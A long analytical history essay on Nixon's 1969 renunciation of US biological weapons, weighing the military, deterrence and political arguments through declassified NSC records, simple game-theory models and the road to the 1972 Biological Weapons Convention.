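Renunciation could influence other governments only if they noticed and believed it, so DuBridge wanted Nixon to publicise the decision widely. The intended message was that the world's strongest military power had worked on biological weapons for 25 years and concluded it did not need them. A government considering its own programme might then doubt that the weapons were worth the money or carried any prestige.

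In January 1970, Meselson wrote the foreword to *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Meselson, Bunn and colleagues, 1970), a set of papers from the National Academy of Sciences. He predicted that Nixon's decisions would encourage other nations to renounce biological weapons, but warned that the effect would depend heavily on how the government carried them out. Limiting research to defence, he wrote, largely or completely removed the need for secrecy at Fort Detrick, so its laboratories could work openly on infectious disease, insect control and pollution. He thought the production plant at Pine Bluff should lose its military role in a way that convinced outsiders, or perhaps be dismantled.

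This was sensible advice, because open laboratories and a closed factory are harder to fake than an announcement. Nixon's secret order made the renunciation less convincing by permitting some research into offensive aspects, which a foreign government could not easily tell from preparation for war.

It was safer for the United States to tell other countries that it did not need biological weapons than to tell them that the weapons were useless, and it was also closer to the truth. Tucker wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition". A foreign official who learned of the Pacific trials might reasonably have concluded that the Americans had found weapons that worked.

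### Why reciprocity was unnecessary

Illustrative scores for American security can show the logic across four outcomes, depending on whether the United States and the Soviet Union each have biological weapons. The score is zero if neither country has them. Suppose that a Soviet arsenal lowers the score by 6 points. Suppose also that an American arsenal raises it by 1 point if the Soviet Union has none and by 2 points if it has one, because it may then add a little to deterrence. Finally, suppose that keeping an American arsenal lowers the score by 4 points because it encourages other states to build their own.

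| | Soviet Union renounces | Soviet Union keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **United States renounces** | 0 | −6 |
| **United States keeps** | −3 | −8 |

The United States would much prefer the Soviet Union to renounce, since both numbers in the left column are higher than those beside them. But it does better by renouncing in either case, by 3 points in the left column and 2 in the right. It therefore loses nothing by going first, and it would welcome a Soviet promise to renounce but does not need one.

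Arms control usually looks different. In a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. The same numbers produce one if American policy has no influence on other states, so that the 4-point cost disappears:

| | Soviet Union renounces | Soviet Union keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **United States renounces** | 0 | −6 |
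| **United States keeps** | +1 | −4 |

Now the United States does better by keeping its weapons, whatever the Soviet Union does. If the Soviet Union faces the same payoffs, both countries keep their weapons and the United States gets −4, although each would get zero if both renounced. In this situation a country should insist on reciprocity and verification, because it gets −6 if it renounces alone.

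The problem the United States faced therefore depends on the size of the effect on other states, *p*. If the Soviet Union renounces its weapons, keeping them yields the United States 1 − *p* and renouncing yields 0, so renouncing is better when *p* is more than 1. If the Soviet Union keeps its weapons, keeping yields −4 − *p* and renouncing yields −6, so renouncing is better when *p* is more than 2. When *p* is between 1 and 2, the United States does better by making the same choice as the Soviet Union. When *p* is below 1, it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

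The size of the Soviet threat does not affect the choice. The 6 points appear in both rows of the right-hand column, so they cancel out. An official could believe that a Soviet biological arsenal was extremely dangerous and still favour renouncing American biological weapons if he thought they would do little to reduce that danger.

The conclusion that the United States was safer without biological weapons, whatever others did, depends on three judgements: that it had another way to deter a biological attack, that its own biological weapons added little military value, and that its choice had some effect on other states.

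The evidence that biological weapons had little military value was good, since it came from the known behaviour of the agents, and even the Joint Chiefs quickly stopped arguing otherwise. It was less certain that nuclear weapons could replace them as a deterrent. In the parallel debate over chemical weapons, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group recorded the objection that a nuclear reply to a chemical attack might prove "too escalatory". It also recorded the opposite argument, that the nuclear threat could be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons. Both arguments apply to biological weapons, and nobody could test either. If American biological weapons deterred a Soviet attack that nuclear weapons would not, their value in the right-hand column might be 5 rather than 2, and the United States should then keep them as long as the Soviet Union did.

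The effect on other states had the least evidence behind it in 1969, because it was a prediction about governments that had not yet decided. What they did later is a separate question. The effect was also probably weaker if the Soviet Union kept its weapons, because other states would still have had a great power to imitate. With these numbers, renunciation has to retain more than half of its 4-point effect on other states in that case for the United States to be safer.

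Once the government accepted all three judgements, even a treaty it could not verify became attractive. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, considering the British proposal for a ban, reported that if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, the treaty would not add to the danger it faced and might restrain others.

### Useless and dangerous at once

An obvious objection is that if biological weapons were too slow and unreliable to be worth having, the United States had little reason to fear anyone else's, but if they were dangerous enough to fear, it had a reason to keep some. Meselson seemed to describe them as both unreliable and dangerous on the same morning, when he told the senators that an anthrax warhead might kill nobody and that biological weapons could threaten the entire human species.

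The reply is that the value of a weapon depends on what else its owner has. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear strike works 95 per cent of the time and a biological attack 50 per cent, and that the two succeed or fail independently. Adding biological weapons then raises a nuclear-armed country's chance that at least one attack works from 95 to 97.5 per cent. For a country with no nuclear weapons, the chance rises from zero to 50 per cent, a gain twenty times as large.

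Weak states may also want different things from biological weapons than strong states do. A general planning an invasion needs to know when the enemy will fall ill and how far the disease will spread. A government that only wants to frighten a stronger neighbour does not need to know either, because a serious possibility of mass death may be enough. Poor defences made the threat more credible. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that no vaccine or preventive treatment would be effective against a large attack or one that used several agents.

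I find no contradiction left in the case of weak states, but the Soviet Union is harder to fit in.

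## The view that the United States should have kept the ability to retaliate

The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so by Meselson's reasoning, biological weapons should have added little to its strength. The Joint Chiefs drew a different lesson from the nuclear balance. In a March 1966 strategy paper, which Mauroni reprinted, they observed that each superpower could devastate the other no matter who struck first. They thought this made all-out nuclear war less likely but conventional forces more important. They concluded that the United States needed "flexible response", the ability to answer an attack at many levels. In 1969 they still wanted biological weapons to be one of the ways it could respond.

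### The gap below nuclear war

Wheeler told the National Security Council on 18 November that if an enemy used biological weapons and the United States had none, the President would have to choose between a massive conventional attack and a nuclear one, which risked escalation. He said it would be a catastrophe if the country could not respond.

If Soviet aircraft had sprayed an incapacitating agent over an American garrison in Europe, most of the soldiers would have spent a week in bed and a few would have died. A president who answered with nuclear weapons would have risked losing American cities over an attack that had killed very few people. Soviet planners might therefore have decided that the nuclear threat was a bluff. A president with biological weapons could have threatened to retaliate with those instead, which he might actually have done.

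Vannoy had gone further in October, according to the National Security Council's minutes. He said that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Kissinger asked whether Wheeler would make this point to the full council, and Vannoy said the Joint Staff would recommend that he do so. The minutes of 18 November do not show Wheeler raising it. Vannoy's point was one of the better arguments for keeping the ability to retaliate, because the case against biological weapons assumed a large American nuclear force. But it applied only if the nuclear limits were very strict, since even a small nuclear force can destroy cities.

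The other agencies answered that biological retaliation would come too late. In a summary for the October meeting, the National Security Council's staff pointed out that the United States would have to detect the attack, deliver a counterattack and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. DuBridge estimated perhaps two weeks for incubation and two more to retaliate. Kissinger's staff called biological deterrence and retaliation "doubtful at best" in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for the same meeting.

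Delay matters less for deterrence than for fighting, because an attacker may still fear a punishment that arrives a month late. But a president also had other ways to retaliate. DuBridge thought it better to resort to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, and Nixon kept the chemical weapons. Wheeler himself had mentioned a conventional response.

A deniable attack was a harder problem. Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency told the October meeting that biological weapons were best suited to secret use. The council's staff admitted that the United States would probably not detect the attack or the attacker, and could do little except improve public health and perhaps its warning devices.

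A simple model shows why an American biological arsenal would not have helped. Suppose an attacker holds back only if

*a* × *w* × *L* > *G*,

where *a* is the chance that the victim identifies him, *w* is the chance that the victim then retaliates, *L* is the damage he would suffer and *G* is what he gains by attacking. For illustration, let the attack be worth 10 to him, and let a biological reply cost him 50 and a nuclear reply 1,000. If the victim is certain to identify him, a biological threat deters him when he puts the chance of retaliation above 20 per cent, and a nuclear threat when he puts it above 1 per cent. Now let the chance of identification fall to 10 per cent. The nuclear threat still works if he puts the chance of retaliation above 10 per cent. The biological threat cannot work at all, because even a certain reply would cost him only 5 on average.

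If Soviet leaders thought an open but limited attack had a below 1 per cent chance of drawing a nuclear reply and a well above 20 per cent chance of drawing a biological one, American biological weapons would have deterred that attack when nuclear weapons could not, but nobody in 1969 could measure those chances.

### Cheap to keep and slow to rebuild

One argument for keeping the weapons was that the agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, according to Wheeler. The American programme was also the only one in the non-communist world, so no ally could supply the weapons if the United States gave them up.

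The Joint Chiefs weighed that small saving against the years it would take to reopen the plant at Pine Bluff. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group recorded their worry that the country could not rebuild its capability "within likely warning times". This is an argument for keeping the weapons as insurance, at the risk of wasting a few million dollars a year, because the country could be exposed for years if it gave them up and then needed them.

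But it was doubtful that the $7 million bought the ability to retaliate on a large scale. Vannoy told the October meeting that the United States had no militarily significant quantities of lethal biological agent. The council's staff wrote that keeping a full capability would mean expanding the existing programmes, and they called the political consequences unacceptable. The cheap programme consisted of a small stock and a factory that could make more, and a force able to retaliate on a large scale would have cost more.

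Kissinger's talking points mentioned a compromise in which the United States would limit the programme to research but keep the existing plant at Pine Bluff ready. His staff wrote that the country could then move quickly to produce agents for offensive use. This was meant to reassure, but it depended on keeping the plant. Once Laird proposed to hand Pine Bluff over to civilian use, the Joint Chiefs' warning about delay was correct. The other agencies had decided that the delay was worth accepting.

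### What the enemy might have

Wheeler also told the council that it was difficult to verify what an enemy had. In May 1966 the Joint Chiefs had endorsed a list of fourteen important gaps in American intelligence, and one was the lack of specific knowledge about Soviet and Chinese biological and chemical warfare. According to the list, this gap prevented effective planning even for defence.

The review did not close the gap in intelligence. In its draft of 15 October 1969, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group called useful intelligence on actual Soviet production and stockpiling of biological weapons "nonexistent". The draft also mentioned a senior Czech defector's account of Warsaw Pact plans to send biological weapons from the Soviet Union to commanders in Eastern Europe to stop or slow an invasion. Neither passage is in the declassified version of the November report. Proctor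 told the October meeting that the CIA knew of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones. Loomis replied that secret use would not seem to require field exercises.

Officials were unsure whether the enemy had biological weapons, and they drew opposite conclusions from that uncertainty. The Joint Chiefs thought it prudent to keep a weapon the enemy might have. The council's staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable" and thought it did not require an American capability. The later discovery of the secret Soviet programme showed that the Joint Chiefs' suspicion was right, but it does not settle whether American weapons would have been any use against that programme.

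The Joint Chiefs had not always treated the matter as urgent. Mauroni noted that their 1966 strategy paper discussed Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons at length but gave only a paragraph to Soviet chemical warfare and did not discuss Soviet biological weapons.

### Research as a hedge against surprise

Every agency wanted some research to continue, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported agreement that defence should get more emphasis. The agencies disagreed about whether defensive research would be enough.

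Its supporters expected researchers to study each new agent and then prepare defences against it. Spiers accepted that this work would require facilities to make agents for testing, which partly answered Vannoy's complaint that nobody could test a defence without a weapon.

The group admitted that the United States would learn less from this than from research for both offence and defence. Offensive research would also have let the country develop a weapon sooner in response to a new threat. But existing weapons offer little protection against a new disease. A stockpile of anthrax, for example, would not have helped an Army doctor treat soldiers infected with an unfamiliar virus.

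The United States had promised better defences, but Mauroni cited assessments by the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, that found American forces poorly defended against weapons of mass destruction in 1991 and 2003. This is a serious criticism of a policy that relied on defence. However, the assessments covered more than biological weapons, and they do not show that a biological arsenal would have made the troops safer.

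### An island and a fever

The Joint Chiefs argued mainly for the ability to retaliate, but they also wanted the option of using incapacitating agents first. In 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had wanted to keep that option open until he had better information on the agents, their military effectiveness and the political consequences of using them.

Vannoy gave the example of capturing an island. American forces would spread an agent that caused a high fever within two to four days and kept people ill for a week or ten days, then land while the defenders were sick. The group's paper presented this as a possible way to take a target with fewer deaths than conventional weapons would cause.

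Kissinger asked whether the agent might kill people who were already weak. Vannoy acknowledged that some children, old people and sick people might die. At the November meeting, Kissinger said of the incapacitants in stock, "What we have is lethal to anyone without two nurses." An invaded island would probably have too few nurses to provide that much care, especially if they had the fever too.

McRae doubted that the plan would work even against soldiers. He said the government had little data on how effective biological weapons would be on an island. He thought a good chemical incapacitant would be more useful because it would act quickly and predictably and not be contagious. The United States did not yet have a good one. Vannoy mentioned 49 tons of a chemical incapacitant but admitted that it was not very good and was hard to stabilise.

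The council's staff could see an advantage in first use only against an enemy that had no defences and could not escalate. The group added that most governments, including most American allies, would consider first use illegal. This was the weakest reason for keeping biological weapons, because it had nothing to do with deterrence and required the United States to start biological warfare for an advantage it could not reliably predict.

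### What the field trials could show

The trials gave the Joint Chiefs a partial answer to the charge that biological weapons were unreliable. Loomis told the October meeting that experiments in the United States had indicated the weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. The Pacific trials of 1964 went further by using live agents.

Trials with harmless bacteria could show how a cloud moved through a subway or a ventilation system, and how many particles people would inhale in different places. But casualties also depend on how many microbes survive in the air, how many it takes to infect a person and how ill that person becomes. The trials could not measure the last two, and they could measure the first only if the harmless bacteria survived in air as well as the real agent did.

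Small differences in survival rates can greatly change how many live microbes reach a target. Suppose a cloud takes an hour to reach a town. If 2 per cent of the surviving microbes die each minute, about 30 per cent are alive when it arrives, but if 10 per cent die each minute, only about 0.2 per cent are. The two clouds could have the same particle count, yet the first would deliver more than 150 times as many live microbes.

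The Pacific trials addressed part of this problem by testing whether real agents could survive and infect animals. The trials could not show how people would react, or what would happen in a built-up city where doctors were treating patients. Five years later, McRae complained about the lack of data, and the minutes do not record anyone citing the trials' results in reply.

The evidence supported deterrence better than it supported a war plan, which needs predictable results. But the trials were secret, and they could deter the Soviet Union only if it learned the results. The trials also gave American officials a reason to fear what the same weapon could do if others had it.

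### Why Wheeler conceded

The Joint Chiefs had been less flexible in May 1966, when they told McNamara that the government should not consider arms control for chemical and biological weapons until it had a national policy on the weapons themselves, or at least a Defense Department position. Mauroni suggested that the armed services may have feared losing the option to use these weapons.

By 1969 chemical weapons were clearly the military's priority. Vannoy said the Joint Chiefs would fight to keep a lethal chemical capability and that they wanted eight tons per division per day. He gave no comparable figure for biological weapons. McRae thought the armed forces would probably not choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances. Kissinger described the biological programme's low priority as "a form of tacit arms control", since attention from senior officials might have raised it.

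Retaliation in kind also made more military sense with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Soldiers under chemical attack have to wear masks and heavy protective clothing, which slow them down. If their side replies with chemicals, the enemy has to wear the same gear. A biological reply might not affect the enemy's troops for days. Wheeler also argued that nobody had ever started using chemical weapons against a nation that had them. He could not claim a similar record for biological deterrence, because the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group knew of no use of biological weapons in modern times.

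Laird's case for separating chemical from biological weapons gave the generals another reason to give up the biological ones. He warned the council that the United States was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability, and giving up the less useful biological weapons might protect it. The minutes do not show that this argument persuaded Wheeler, who had already conceded.

The Army had more to lose, since it ran the laboratories and the plant. Mauroni concluded from the documents that the Army in particular had argued for keeping both kinds of weapon. But Wheeler, the only officer listed at the November meeting, spoke for all the services. Once he had asked only for a small defensive programme, nobody else there was likely to defend the Army's biological weapons.

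If the generals hoped to save the chemical programme, they only partly succeeded. Mauroni wrote that Congress and others failed to distinguish chemical from biological weapons, and that this hurt efforts to modernise chemical weapons.

### The argument after 1969

Mauroni is sympathetic to the Joint Chiefs' reasoning. In 2014 he argued that chemical and biological weapons had provided "a buffer" between conventional and nuclear war, and he called it naive to assume that a world without unconventional weapons would be safer. But he does not call the renunciation of biological weapons an error in any of his ten conclusions. He relies on a large collection of official papers, which are good evidence of what officials believed about deterrence but cannot show whether American biological weapons ever deterred anyone. The Soviet Union might have refrained from a biological attack because of American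 nuclear weapons, or because it never wanted to launch one.

In the 1980s the argument for retaliation in kind succeeded again, but only for chemical weapons, when President Reagan persuaded Congress to restart their production. He could not have done the same for biological weapons without abandoning the 1972 Convention. His successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the chemical programme in anticipation of a global ban. That decision gave up the weapons DuBridge had preferred to a nuclear reply and left later presidents to choose between conventional and nuclear retaliation, the choice Wheeler had described in 1969.

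## The view that it was a political gesture that gave up little

A more sceptical account gives a smaller role to Meselson's and the Joint Chiefs' arguments about what biological weapons would do in a war. On this reading, the weak military case for the weapons allowed Nixon to give them up, but he acted for political reasons. He wanted to quiet criticism of the war in Vietnam, look like a peacemaker, and protect the chemical weapons that the services valued more.

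### Publicity

Public opinion was part of the review from the start. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes the letter in which Laird asked Kissinger for a review. Laird was worried about the structure of the programmes, national policy and "our public posture".

On the eve of the council meeting, Laird complained to Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, an objection about public opinion. When they spoke again shortly before noon the next day, he gave a military reason, which was that he did not think biological warfare was a strategic weapon, according to the notes that Mauroni reprinted. The official who pressed hardest on public relations therefore also held the military view, and the notes do not show which mattered more to him.

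At the council meeting that afternoon, Laird asked for a plan to handle Congress and the public, and Nixon said the options paper was not a good one. Nixon called public relations "very important" and wanted a positive statement that presented the decision as "an example of the right leadership". He also suggested moving some biological programmes to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where the government could still get all the information it needed. "That relaxes the scientists," he said. This is the most cynical remark in the minutes, because he was proposing to calm the critics by changing which department did the work.

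All of this came after Wheeler had conceded. A president who has more or less settled what to do will normally ask how to present it, so the remarks show that Nixon wanted credit but are poor evidence that he would have decided differently without it. The options paper is stronger evidence, because Kissinger sent it to Nixon before the meeting. It recorded an argument that the United States "could gain political benefits without tying our hands" by supporting the British draft treaty in principle. But that argument was about a treaty, and the paper's case against the weapons themselves was entirely military and legal.

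### Vietnam

Nixon had said in his inaugural address that "the greatest honor history can bestow is the title of peacemaker". The Vietnam War had killed about 34,000 Americans before he took office, and it was still going on ten months later. Large crowds demonstrated against it on 15 October and again on 15 November, three days before the National Security Council met. In his written statement on the weapons, Nixon called the decisions "an initiative toward peace".

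The war had also made chemical and biological weapons a diplomatic embarrassment. The Soviet Union denounced the American use of tear gas and herbicides as "a crime against humanity". At home, according to the CBW Events chronology, the New York Times wrote in April 1969 that American practice in Vietnam violated the spirit of the Geneva Protocol, if not the letter. Bidgood and Revill cite a CIA report from that year which described the United States as apprehensive about reopening its argument with the Soviet Union over tear gas. They suggest that Britain may have had this partly in mind when it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone.

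A separate step on biological weapons suited Nixon for the same reason, since he could support disarmament without discussing tear gas. He won some praise for it, and in November 1970 the Swedish ambassador Alva Myrdal called the renunciation the only true disarmament since the Second World War. But the criticism over Vietnam continued, and the General Assembly's hostile vote came only three weeks after his 1969 announcement.

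Nixon could have hoped for relief from political pressure even though he didn't get it. That pressure explains why he had to do something, but he could have met most of it without giving up an entire class of weapons. Yost told the council that there would be no immediate problem at the United Nations if the United States took a generally cooperative position, and he was content with a Canadian proposal to send the subject back to the negotiators in Geneva. In Congress, the main demand was for another chance to ratify the Geneva Protocol, and ratification would have left the arsenal intact.

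### Saving the chemical weapons

The evidence that Laird wanted to protect chemical weapons is stronger. He had warned the council against treating the two kinds of weapon together. In his talking points for the meeting, which Mauroni summarised, he was advised to give up offensive biological weapons but keep the chemical stocks in Europe and the ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. In July he had told his staff that the overseas stocks were very small and that the comparison with Soviet capability was "frightening".

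He had also been working on this in public. In August he supported a Senate amendment requiring regular reports to Congress on these weapons, and in his press release he treated "chemical warfare" and "biological research" as separate subjects.

The council even discussed new chemical weapons. DuBridge wanted the announcement to mention binary munitions, which keep two less dangerous ingredients apart until the weapon is on its way to the target. Laird said the United States was close to having them. Nixon left them out of his statement, where they would have seemed inconsistent with an initiative toward peace.

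Bidgood and Revill conclude that the renunciation effectively preserved the chemical capability until the global ban on chemical weapons decades later. Mauroni complains that Congress kept confusing chemical and biological weapons, but his complaint is about modernisation. The old chemical stockpile survived while its replacement stalled, so Laird got perhaps half of what he wanted.

Laird was prepared to give up biological weapons as a political tactic to keep chemical ones, because he made the military judgement that only chemical weapons deterred anybody.

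### The talks with Moscow

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, on nuclear weapons, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, the day before the National Security Council met. Nixon may have wanted to avoid a fight with the armed services over a minor weapon when he needed their support on nuclear missiles.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The minutes of 18 November mention the nuclear talks only as an example of how to brief Congress, and once Wheeler had given way, little was left to fight about. The services would have fought for chemical weapons, as Vannoy had said in October, but Nixon avoided that fight by keeping them. The wish to avoid a fight with the bureaucracy therefore explains why he kept chemical weapons better than it explains why he gave up biological ones.

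Nixon also does not seem to have used the decision to prepare for negotiations with Moscow. Kissinger told the British ambassador about it the day before the announcement, according to the State Department, but Bidgood and Revill found no sign of advance discussion with the Soviet Union. They think the renunciation helped open the way for nuclear agreements, which Washington considered more pressing. This benefit may not have been one of the reasons for the decision.

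### Nixon's later indifference

Nixon later showed little sign of pride in the renunciation. The State Department's *Note on Sources* for its volume on arms control describes him as usually leaving the subject to others, although it counts chemical and biological weapons among the cases in which the White House took part. Bidgood and Revill cite an editorial note in that volume (Document 256) as evidence that he was privately dismissive of the 1972 Convention. They add that his memoirs omit the renunciation, which the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon found puzzling. Mauroni complains more broadly that political leaders' autobiographies, which would include Kissinger's, give no detail on these weapons. He attributes this to secrecy or fear of the public's reaction.

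Nixon's scorn for the Convention is consistent with the security argument. If he thought biological weapons were nearly worthless to the United States, a treaty banning them would have seemed unimportant to him, especially since nobody could verify compliance. His silence about the decision in his memoirs is also ambiguous. It suggests that he did not care much about the decision, but if he had acted mainly for the credit, he would have had good reason to claim it again.

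### The historians' dispute

Historians disagree about why Nixon made the decision, partly because they have studied different people. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), concentrated on scientists, especially Meselson, who had organised a petition to President Johnson. They wrote while the council's minutes were still secret, so they knew much more about the scientists' campaign than about the discussion it was meant to influence.

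Robert McElroy, in *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), stressed that the public found these weapons morally repugnant. Jonathan Tucker, in his 2002 article *A Farewell to Germs*, gave more weight to the television reports of early 1969 and to the scientists inside the government. He thought Nixon treated the matter as a military and political question rather than an ethical one. The two accounts overlap, because Nixon did not have to share the public's revulsion to see that it made biological weapons politically hard to defend. Laird made that point in his telephone call. But revulsion alone does not explain the decision, since many people were also revolted by poison gas, which Nixon kept.

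James Revill, who later co-wrote the UNIDIR study, argued in a 2018 article that international arms control was a major factor. He also suggested that Nixon may have wanted to draw attention away from Vietnam. The arms control explanation fits the purpose of the review, since the National Security Council's staff described the review as a foundation for both military doctrine and American negotiating positions. Diplomacy also shaped the form of the decision, because the British had already separated biological weapons from chemical ones. But Yost's advice is evidence against diplomacy as the main cause.

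Bidgood and Revill combine most of these explanations and add another, the economic strain of the arms race. This last explanation is weak because the biological programme was cheap and Nixon kept part of it.

### If the services had wanted the weapon

Comparing similar cases that ended differently makes the causes easier to separate. Meselson began collecting signatures for his petition to Johnson in September 1966. Thousands of scientists signed it, but Johnson did not answer publicly and American policy did not change. The agents were just as slow and unpredictable then as in 1969. So a good argument against the weapons was not enough while few people outside the government were paying attention. The comparison is imperfect because by 1969 there was a new president and Britain had made its proposal.

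Nixon's treatment of other weapons in 1969 suggests that public pressure was not enough to make him give up a weapon. Tear gas and herbicides attracted the most criticism abroad, but American troops were using both every week, and Nixon exempted them from his promises. Nerve gas had caused the best-known accidents, but the Joint Chiefs wanted it as a deterrent, and Nixon kept that too. If he had only wanted to please his critics, he would have started with the weapons they complained about most.

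Nixon probably would not have given up biological weapons if the services had wanted them as much as they wanted chemical ones. Moon wrote that "military men generally did not feel comfortable with these weapons", and Wheeler's quick concession supports that claim. The toxin decision of February 1970 is a partial exception, because Nixon refused the Joint Chiefs' request to keep toxins, but they had not considered the loss serious.

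The sceptical reading is right that Nixon gave up little by the standards of his own armed forces, but its claim that politics was the cause is less convincing. Nixon had political reasons to take up the subject and make a public gesture, but he chose which weapon to give up based on the military assessment.

### The stage of development

Bidgood and Revill compared the renunciation with two nuclear cases and concluded that unilateral steps "may be more viable" once the development or production of a weapon has levelled off. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests as the Soviet Union was finishing a round of modernisation, but the United States was still developing new weapons, and the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda. Both countries had largely finished modernising when President George H. W. Bush announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons on 27 September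 1991. Gorbachev replied with cuts of his own on 5 October.

The pattern makes sense because a government that expects little more from a weapon loses less by stopping, and the officials who run the programme have fewer new projects to defend. But it rests on only three cases, and relations between the superpowers were also far better in 1991 than in 1985. Bidgood and Revill themselves write that the influence of weapons development on the 1991 cuts "remains unclear".

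The 1969 case fits the pattern only loosely. The Army had recently shown in trials at sea that biological weapons might work on a large scale, so the science had not obviously stopped advancing. But military interest had levelled off. The arsenal was small, and nobody was pressing hard for a bigger one.

The nuclear cases also suggest that it matters how far the rival's programme has progressed. In 1985 the Soviet Union had little more to gain from testing for the moment, but the United States still had more to gain and kept testing. In 1969 American intelligence did not know how advanced the Soviet biological programme was. Nixon could judge whether the United States could give up biological weapons without losing much, but he had no good way to judge whether the Soviet Union could.

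### Mixed motives and the security argument

Nixon's decision could have been sound even if he made it for publicity, because his motives do not affect whether the United States was safer without biological weapons.

Nixon's motives affect how much other governments could learn from the decision. The security argument relied partly on persuading them that biological weapons were not worth having. Suppose a foreign official thinks the weapons are equally likely to be useful or useless to a nuclear power. He believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States would renounce them if they were useless, and a 10 per cent chance if they were useful. After the announcement, he should put the chance that they are useless at 89 per cent. If he thinks the protests over Vietnam could have raised the chance of Nixon giving up useful weapons to 40 per cent, the announcement should raise his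 estimate only to 67 per cent.

The United States gave up little, and this had a mixed effect on such an official. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a rival to reciprocate to give up enough to prove their sincerity. By that standard, renouncing a weapon the generals hardly wanted proved little about American goodwill. The generals' indifference was also the most persuasive sign that the weapon had little military value, but the minutes that recorded it were secret.

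## What other governments did: the 1972 Convention and the spread of biological weapons

Supporters of the renunciation expected other governments to follow the American example, either by joining a treaty or by not pursuing biological weapons. A treaty opened for signature within two and a half years, and only a few more states later sought the weapons. It is much harder to show that Nixon's decision caused either outcome.

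### From the British draft to the Convention

Britain suggested a separate ban on biological weapons sixteen months before Nixon gave them up. In July 1968, according to Bidgood and Revill, it told the disarmament conference in Geneva that "it may be easier first to tackle agents of biological warfare". It presented a draft treaty on 10 July 1969 and a revised version on 26 August, which Nixon endorsed in November. The draft banned using the weapons as well as making and possessing them, and it allowed the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that someone had used them.

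The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. It submitted its own proposal to the General Assembly that autumn, and Rogers discussed it with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Soviet diplomats argued that a treaty on biological weapons alone would weaken the Geneva Protocol, which covered both kinds, and make chemical weapons look more acceptable. The US government would not accept a combined ban because it had just decided to keep its chemical arsenal.

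The Soviet position began to change in the summer of 1970, and in August American diplomats in Geneva reported "significant indications" that Moscow might negotiate on biological weapons separately. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union presented a draft that dealt with biological weapons separately, and Guhin told Kissinger it was a substantial shift towards the American position. From then on the two governments negotiated mainly with each other, and they presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

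Bidgood and Revill conclude that the renunciation helped to generate momentum for the treaty. It removed one obstacle, since a government that joins a ban on possessing a weapon must give that weapon up. But the United States could have removed the same obstacle by agreeing to disarm during the negotiations, as governments usually do. The best evidence that acting first made a difference is Britain's change to its draft treaty. The 1969 draft covered only agents that infect or infest their victims, but Britain added toxins in August 1970, six months after Nixon renounced them.

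The Soviet shift is harder to credit to Nixon because it came sixteen months after his announcement, when Moscow had other reasons to want an agreement. Its relations with China had deteriorated, the arms race was expensive, and both superpowers cared far more about limiting nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill think the superpowers used the biological talks to advance the nuclear ones. The two governments signed their first nuclear arms agreements on 26 May 1972, less than seven weeks after signing the Convention.

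The nuclear talks explain why the Soviet Union wanted an agreement, but not why it agreed on biological weapons in particular. Britain had made them a separate subject, and after Nixon's renunciation the United States had almost nothing more to give up under a ban. The Soviet Union also gave up little, since it signed the treaty and secretly kept its programme. A treaty would still have been possible without the renunciation, but the Joint Chiefs would have had another chance to argue for keeping the arsenal, and agreement might have taken longer.

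### What the Convention bans

Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work, such as making vaccines, aims to prevent disease.) The Convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents for hostile purposes, and parties may not help anyone else acquire biological weapons. Parties had nine months after the Convention took effect to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

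The Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose rather than by listing organisms, so it covers even microbes that nobody had discovered in 1972. But it allows a laboratory to hold anthrax to test a vaccine, and it limits the quantity to what that purpose justifies without giving a figure. Someone who found a freezer full of anthrax would have to know what the laboratory was working on before calling it a violation. Nixon's secret order on defensive research had the same weakness.

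The Convention's main prohibition does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol already covered. The parties agreed in 1996 that it effectively prohibits use too.

A party that suspects another of breaking the Convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, giving whatever evidence it has. The Council may then open an investigation, and every party has to cooperate. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision to investigate. The Soviet Union was one of them, so it could block an investigation of itself even if another government had good evidence against it.

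Nobody made a formal complaint during the Convention's first 47 years in force. In October 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

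### Whether disarming first cost the United States inspections

Nixon's critics could say that he gave away the one thing American negotiators could trade for inspections. If Soviet leaders had wanted the American programme ended more than they wanted to keep foreign inspectors out, they would have accepted inspections in exchange for American disarmament. After November 1969 they had no reason to make that trade, because Nixon had already renounced the programme.

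This is correct, but the United States lost something only if *V* could have exceeded *C*. The American arsenal was small, and American generals thought little of it. Soviet governments had resisted inspectors for years. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963, Khrushchev offered at most two or three visits a year to the sites of suspicious earth tremors. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would have had to enter laboratories and drug factories.

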